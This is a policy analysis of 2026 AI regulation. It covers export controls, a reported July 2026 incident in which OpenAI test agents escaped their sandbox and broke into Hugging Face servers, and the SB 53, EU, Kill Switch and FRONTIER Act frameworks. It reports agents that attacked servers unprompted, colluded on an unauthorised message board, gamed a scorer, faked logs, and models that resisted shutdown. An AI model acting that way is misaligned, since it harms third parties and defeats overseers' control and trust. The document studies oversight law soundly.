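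Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This check could detect a server that had been moved from Singapore to Shenzhen. It would not show whether a Chinese company was renting a server in Singapore, or what any customer was training. It would improve safety most if regulators combined it with reports on large training runs, like those Biden's 2023 order required from cloud companies.

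China also restricts technology exports, and its control list has included content-recommendation algorithms since 2020. A Chinese licence requirement for exporting model weights could matter more to catastrophic risk than the American controls on closed models, because so many capable Chinese models are open-weight.

### What export rules cannot reach

Export law doesn't govern what Americans do with American models inside the United States. A US company can train a model of any size and let its American staff run it without a licence. If the model escaped the company's controls and damaged a US power grid, the company would not necessarily have exported anything. The order of 12 June could have denied Anthropic's foreign engineers access to such a model, but it could not have made the company stop running it.

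Export rules also don't cover published weights. The Diffusion rule applied only to closed models, and the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. A ban imposed before publication might stop an American developer from releasing a model, but it would not stop a Chinese company from releasing one it had trained in China. Export controls could prevent that release only if chip restrictions kept the company from training the model.

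Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, and would do better to regulate it at home. Chip controls can still be useful for the delay they cause, if others use the time to build defences. But CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight had a good reason to keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one that no government could switch off.

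## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, read against the laws

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU's rules for nearly a year. But a California official said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

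### What happened and who stopped it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an internal test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the open internet. The agents reached the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

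Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but one agent running on it also executed code on a Hugging Face server. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI also let investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for six days, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.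 The public account of both therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test, told Hugging Face and stopped the test. It disclosed its role the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It halted training and use of the main research model on 25 July. OpenAI describes all the steps it took as its own decisions, not responses to a government order.

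OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Since OpenAI was able to stop its models, a law that only required this ability would probably have made little difference. SB 1047 would also have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down, which might have helped if OpenAI's conditions had covered the events of late June.

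### California's four kinds of incident

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked whether the office had received any reports through its portal, and Snow did not answer directly. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

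Neither official explained how the attack compared with each of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident. The comparison below is unofficial and based on the published facts.

Snow's conclusion looks right for three of the four. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control each count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, said that loss of control had technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet classify the attack. His answer would make no difference under SB 53 unless someone had been injured.

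Harm from a catastrophic risk also seems to be ruled out, but only because the damage was too small. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the act lists both as ways a catastrophe can arise. However, no public estimate puts the losses anywhere near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised in part and caused a smaller harm. If that were enough, the act's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion would do very little to limit reporting.

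The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer, comes much closer to fitting the attack. It doesn't require injury or damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only a test designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which makes it hard to argue that the test was meant to produce them.

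It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the act requires. Exploiting a flaw in a security system need not involve deception. The agents' efforts to cheat are better evidence of it. Greenblatt says they worked together for days to trick the test's scoring software and tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local reports that they faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did so to mislead the people or programs watching them, they used deception to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. If they were only trying to get a better score, OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor.

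The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lindsay told the hearing that the test conditions were not representative of how OpenAI normally deploys its models. That helps the company, but OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that the agents' abilities mark "a critical shift in the security landscape". Agents that can break into a technology company and falsify the record could do far more harm inside an electricity network. There is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the attack, but it is not conclusive, because the deception itself must demonstrate the risk, and much of the alarm here comes from the hacking.

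Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. His word "threshold" also fits the tests for injury and damage better than the test for deception. Other accounts of the act omit deception, including the legislature's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state may never have considered deception as a ground, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

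If the deception rule applied and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. If the company learned about the logs only during the outside review, the deadline would have been later. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models probably fall on the same side of SB 53's compute threshold.

Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the reporting duty. In 2025 Wiener's office described an earlier version of SB 53 as requiring reports of major cyberattacks and loss of model control. Amendments then limited the reporting of some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text partly supports him, since it would have required a report when a model's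 unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

A similar case at Anthropic shows how much SB 53's reporting duty depends on the deception rule. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Its witness, Kyla Guru, told the August hearing that an outside evaluator had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake. Claude had not broken out of anything and, on her account, had not tricked its developer. Without deception, injury or catastrophic damage, SB 53 would not require a report. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model. The act would not cover that model, whatever it had done.

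Besides requiring incident reports, SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own frontier AI framework, which must address the risk of an internally used model getting around the company's oversight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask whether OpenAI broke a commitment in the framework by leaving the June test running or by resuming tests on 7 July. The public can't tell whether OpenAI had warned officials about the research model, because the internal-use summaries it owed the state are confidential.

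New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not in force in July. Both use California's four kinds of incident, so the same argument about deception would have arisen under them.

### Whether the EU's rules covered the attack

OpenAI already had duties under the EU's AI Act in July, but if it broke the reporting rule that month, no European official could yet have fined it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, applies only once a model is on the market. On that view, the research model was exempt. The Commission has not publicly ruled on the point in this case, and the Act's text and preamble leave room for a wider reading.

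If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by mid-July, Article 55 covered at least one of the two models, however the dispute is resolved. OpenAI could object that the test version ran without the commercial product's safeguards, but this seems weak, because removing the filters around a model does not make it a different model. The company might still have been able to limit its report to what the GPT-5.6 agents did, leaving out most of the attack.

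OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers a company's own use of a model. The Code would not have required OpenAI to send the AI Office a Model Report for a research model it never meant to sell. But reporting an incident makes sense at any stage, because the harm to a victim is the same whether or not the model is for sale.

The attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code requires companies to report within five days even if it causes no injury or billion-dollar loss. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models might be responsible, a first report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious because the agents obtained only limited internal data. That argument would be hard to defend, since the agents gained administrator-level access to part of another company's systems. Whether OpenAI reported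 the attack to the AI Office is not public, and its disclosure on 21 July would not have replaced such a report.

OpenAI's report of another incident may weaken its position. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and exchanged messages through roughly 18,000 posts. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about this, according to The Next Web, although nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. It would therefore be awkward for OpenAI to call the Hugging Face break-in too minor to report. But neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the wiki report was meant to satisfy or whether the agents used a released model, so the report does not show that the EU's rules cover research models.

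### What the authorities did

State attorneys general mostly did not use AI laws in their response. In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency and accountability (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They told the company to preserve its records of the attack (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026) and to stop the kind of testing that had led to it. OpenAI had already halted the test, and the letter did not have the force of a court order.

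Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, is investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's consumer-protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Those laws fit the facts awkwardly because the main model was never a consumer product and the main victim was another technology company. A claim that OpenAI misled its customers about safety might fit better, if Marshall found evidence for it.

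In California, Bonta has also announced an investigation. Snow said his office was re-examining SB 53's thresholds and had briefed developers on their reporting duties. He acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents because companies had chosen to disclose them. The Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a hearing on the act's results for 27 October.

The European Commission has not named the developers that received its information requests in late August, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had to answer questions about Hugging Face.

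OpenAI faces a Senate inquiry into the attack and a broader Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. Other members had already proposed a bill in July called the AI Kill Switch Act.

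## The AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the US secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It is still a proposal, and in late November it was with the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

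The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, as Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out. That was the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face announced it. The timing helps explain why the bill's text fits the attack so poorly.

### Which companies the bill covers

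Press accounts differ on who would have to comply. Broadband Breakfast describes two tests, one for training cost and one for revenue. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* emphasises that a federal agency would settle the details. The text itself, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets four conditions, and a company has duties only if all four are met:

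- the computing power used to develop the AI system would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices;
- the company operates the system, or operates another system that incorporates it;
- the company makes it available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism;
- the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

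A company can meet these conditions without having developed the model. A software firm that earned $600 million from a coding assistant built on another developer's model would meet them, although it could switch off only its own assistant, not the underlying model. TechTarget expects the bill to apply to large systems builders as well as AI developers. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

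The revenue condition is ambiguous. California's SB 53 counts a company's total revenue, but this bill counts only revenue "from such technology". If that means one particular model, the law would never cover a new model at release, because the model earned nothing the year before. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, would not have been covered until at least January 2027. Developers often replace their best models within a year, so a model could be replaced before the law applied to it. If the phrase means all of a company's expensive models together, the largest developers would qualify immediately. The second reading makes better sense of the bill.

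The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could fix this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do and how companies make the weights available. Roll Call reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill doesn't expressly give it the power to change the definition of an incident.

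### What a company must be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model no longer produces answers or takes actions;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
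- shut the system down.

Operators would probably use the third ability most often. If a criminal group were using forty accounts to attack water companies, the operator could suspend those accounts and leave everyone else's service running.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The 2024 bill SB 1047 expressly included training in its definition of a "full shutdown". CISA could adopt a similar definition, but the bill does not require it to.

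When writing the rules, the secretary must consider a graduated framework for responding to a credible risk of an incident. Its measures include slowing the model's output, limiting users' access or the model's computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. A company might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, described the principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The text is looser, since the secretary need not adopt the framework and may order a shutdown without trying anything milder, provided the order is proportionate.

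The bill also does not require anyone to test the shutdown procedure. It excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore learn during an emergency that its shutdown procedure did not work, fix it three weeks later and owe no penalty for the defect. CISA could close much of this gap by requiring regular drills.

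### Covered incidents and loss of control

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds, and each counts only if it occurs outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
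- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

These thresholds are far below SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion, and three of the four kinds require no harm at all.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four non-exhaustive examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context", altering operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Read literally, the definition would also cover an agent that was asked to tidy a calendar and started soliciting customer reviews.

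The definition includes even the mildest deviations on the severity scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. Companies might therefore send CISA thousands of trivial reports. The same low threshold applies to the shutdown power.

### From a finding to a compliance check

Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary, acting through CISA's director, consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary may then order the company to take action proportionate to the incident, including any of the four actions above.

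As soon as practicable, the company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), tell operators and users, as far as it can, how the order may affect them, and then confirm to the secretary that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance itself through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The secretary must also send Congress a report on the finding and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

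The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it.

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the secretary could impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, or $20 million for each day that a company defied an emergency order. The higher figure is about a quarter of an average day's revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion a year, and nearly fifteen days' revenue for one that brings in $500 million. The secretary could also refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the law.

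The secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, though supporters often describe a wider power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, credible risk appears only in the framework that the secretary must consider when writing the rules on technical capability. If government testers found that a released model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the secretary could not order it offline on that result alone.

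The condition matters far more for misuse than for loss of control. A system that hides its actions or resists shutdown has caused an incident even before anyone is hurt. But when someone misuses a model that does what they ask, the most likely ground for an order is the second kind of incident, which requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

In their announcement, the sponsors also claim that the bill addresses the problem behind the June export order, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That looks doubtful. On the public evidence, researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but nobody had died and the model had neither concealed anything nor pursued a goal of its own. Even under the bill, officials would probably have had to use export law, which the bill leaves unchanged.

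### The July attack under the bill

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* noted on the day of the bill's introduction that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because the bill excludes structured testing.

A government lawyer could answer that the break-in happened outside the test, on another company's servers. The definition of red-teaming supports this, since it requires a "controlled environment" and the agents had already reached the open internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI's test was structured. The exclusion would probably apply, though a judge might hesitate to treat an attack on another company's servers as part of a test.

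The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers try to provoke deception and sabotage, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. An exclusion limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would serve the same purpose without excluding the July attack.

The revenue and availability conditions raise a separate problem, because most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude that model. The text also allows a wider reading, because availability and revenue are conditions on the company, while the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. Once OpenAI qualified through its commercial products, its duties might extend to every sufficiently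 expensive model it had, including unreleased ones. On either reading, a laboratory with no outside customers would be exempt, however dangerous its model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part, generated no revenue in 2025. If the revenue condition applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Sol in July either.

Even if every condition had been met, an order would have come too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. Its staff had discovered the takeover of an internal system on 5 July. If that had counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

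An order might have been more useful afterwards. It would have required OpenAI to preserve the evidence and CISA to check that the models had stopped. OpenAI found one more version of the research model on 29 July, after reportedly shutting down all work on that model family. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has called for mandatory incident reports, defined government powers and greater visibility into companies' internal use of models. The bill includes versions of the first two but would need clearer wording to provide the third.

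### Copies on other people's computers

A company that controls the servers can stop a model fairly easily. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Anthropic's quick response to the June export order suggests that compliance would take little effort for the large hosted services, and that the power to order a shutdown would have more effect than the requirement to be able to carry one out.

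Even a hosted model can be hard to stop completely. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that companies spread their systems across many data centres, with backups to keep them running through an outage. Whoever shuts the model down has to know everywhere it is running and make sure the backups don't restart it.

Vermeer considers a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". If an agent copied its weights to rented servers abroad, the secretary could issue an order, because the bill treats unauthorised access to the weights as loss of control. But the order would go to the company that had lost control of the weights, and that company could stop only the machines it controlled. Unlike SB 1047, H.R. 9917 places no separate duty on companies that only rent out servers.

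Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that manufacturers could design data-centre chips to work only while they kept receiving a message from the authorities. Cutting off the message would stop a stolen model as well as an authorised one. It would not affect older chips or others without the feature, and anyone who could block the message could shut down whole data centres.

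Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle than stolen copies, because the developer gives the copies away. Lieu acknowledged in August that the bill as written would not affect them. He explained in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that people can change the models however they like after release, so officials can't work with the company to fix them. A company that also ran its open model as a large paid service might have to be able to stop that service, but its customers could keep using downloaded copies.

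CISA could include open-weight developers in the definitions, since it has to consider how companies release their weights, but it could not give those developers a way to stop copies running on other people's computers. A rule requiring a reliable shutdown for every copy would in practice prohibit open release of the covered models. If Congress wants that prohibition, it should decide on it openly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that American law does not govern Chinese systems and that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage.

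Models have also tried to avoid shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, according to Semafor. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton doubts that switches will work in the long run. In Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI*, he predicts that a superintelligent system could persuade the people in charge not to use them. This is a serious objection to relying on a switch alone, and a reason to set the conditions for using it in advance, so that the decision depends less on a conversation during the emergency. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School likewise told Hall that companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer".

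### Dependent services and the security of the switch

A sudden shutdown could do great harm. If a hospital used a hosted model to check prescriptions and the model was shut down overnight, staff would need another way to catch dangerous drug combinations within minutes. The Indian Express points to power grids and financial systems, which are so interconnected that a failure in one place can spread. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about ordinary businesses.

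The bill partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the suggested measures include switching to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would be a good solution only if it didn't have the same fault. The bill does not require hospitals or grid operators to have their own fallback, and it allows the company to notify them after cutting off the service. A duty to prepare would be most useful if it applied to customers such as hospitals, because only they know which of their operations depend on the model.

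The switch could also become a target. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device that would have let the US government decrypt private communications, and critics warned that attackers might exploit the same access. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also treats the switch itself as dangerous.

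The comparison is limited because H.R. 9917 would leave the switch with the company, which would receive orders from the secretary. The government would not hold a remote control or a secret key. Anyone who hosts a model already has some way to turn it off, which an attacker could try to seize. The danger would grow if CISA's rules required a single command that stopped everything immediately. Requiring two people to approve that command would make sabotage harder but would also slow a real emergency shutdown.

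Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's minimum and do no more, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". That can happen with any minimum standard, but it is a stronger argument for requiring drills and revising the rules than for having no requirement, since without one a company can do even less. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, responds to the related complaint about innovation by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Lieu adds that the bill does not restrict how companies build their models.

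### Who should hold the switch

The fear of political abuse is better founded. The Next Web notes that the bill would give the shutdown power to an administration that has blacklisted Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left". Anthropic is suing. Thierer says a government kill switch for any communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it, and Reason notes that Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch partly because of the threat to free speech.

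Lieu's best answer is the order of June 2026, when officials had to improvise with export law and sent a letter that gave no reasons. He argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. H.R. 9917 would improve on the June letter by requiring the secretary to make a defined finding, consult other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress, and by giving the company a clear route to court.

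The safeguards are still weak for so strong a power. A hostile secretary could look for some minor unintended behaviour, call it loss of control and suspend a popular model. The company's first appeal would go to the same secretary, and the order could last indefinitely unless a court intervened. Congress could reduce the danger by adding an expiry date and requiring more serious grounds for a suspension than for a report. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 specifies who gives the order, but lets officials decide much of what is shut off and when.

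Foreign governments also have reason to care, because an order could cut off their hospitals and banks. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll is evidence that voters want companies to be required to have a shutdown switch, but weaker evidence that voters want the homeland security secretary to decide when companies use it.

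Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed leaving that decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the idea, saying another study could delay action.

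Kennedy's approach removes the risk of a political shutdown order but depends on companies acting against their own commercial interests. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", since a shutdown costs a company money and helps its competitors. OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests in early July somewhat supports that view.

Two days after Paul's objection, California Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an executive order creating an expert panel on AI safety. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems, but the order does not require companies to build one. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass H.R. 9917 before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not, he will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking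 member there.

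## Federal bills that would let the government suspend a model, 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the day the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House. The FRONTIER Act is the broader bill, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model before it had harmed anyone. By September three senators were negotiating a similar power, and in October Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft. All of these texts are still proposals.

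### Executive orders and a voluntary accord

Congress has not passed a law designed to stop a dangerous model. The Trump administration has relied on executive orders and companies' promises, and its December 2025 order targeted state AI laws.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

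An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after this order appeared. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued this since the order came out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government can still sue. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both challenged Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. EPIC says the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements.

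An order of 2 June 2026 set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Developers can decline to take part, so officials can't use the reviews to hold back a model that does badly. Ten days later, when officials wanted to restrict two Anthropic models, they used export law.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable.

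### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began as the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier carries all the duties of the one before it.

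- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance, register with the Commerce Department and normally report every three months on risks from internal use.
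- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The June draft had set its main threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, as California's SB 53 does. Because the bill counts spending, it covers some companies that a revenue test would exclude. A laboratory that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier, but the secretary could still suspend its model because emergency orders can cover any frontier developer.

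A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements could set common danger thresholds, which California lets each company choose. The under secretary could raise the bill's own thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so if better methods made a dangerous capability possible with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

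The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, including the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill also counts help with a cyber weapon if that help isn't publicly available, so it could cover an attack that a person directs, which SB 53 leaves out.

The list of reportable incidents is also broader, and includes theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The developer has 72 hours to report either. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, linked the bill to that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if the attack on Hugging Face had counted, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, the day the bill was introduced.

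### When a risk is acceptable

The licensed verifier must judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires an auditor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

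The obvious way to apply the definition is to compare expected benefits with expected harms, which can give disturbing results. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits but estimates a 1 per cent chance that it will help cause a pandemic that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected 10,000 deaths amount to $100 billion in harm. This is half the expected benefit, so the mitigation is acceptable.

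The bill does not require this calculation, and a verifier could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But the wording allows more risk as a model becomes more useful, even if the people who would benefit are not the people who might die. A fixed ceiling on the probability of disaster would avoid both problems. Today's tests can't estimate that probability precisely enough to apply a ceiling, but weighing risks against benefits requires the same estimate and several other guesses.

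A bad assessment would not by itself stop a release. The verifier recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on that response, and the results go to the under secretary. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommendations, though the under secretary's rules could.

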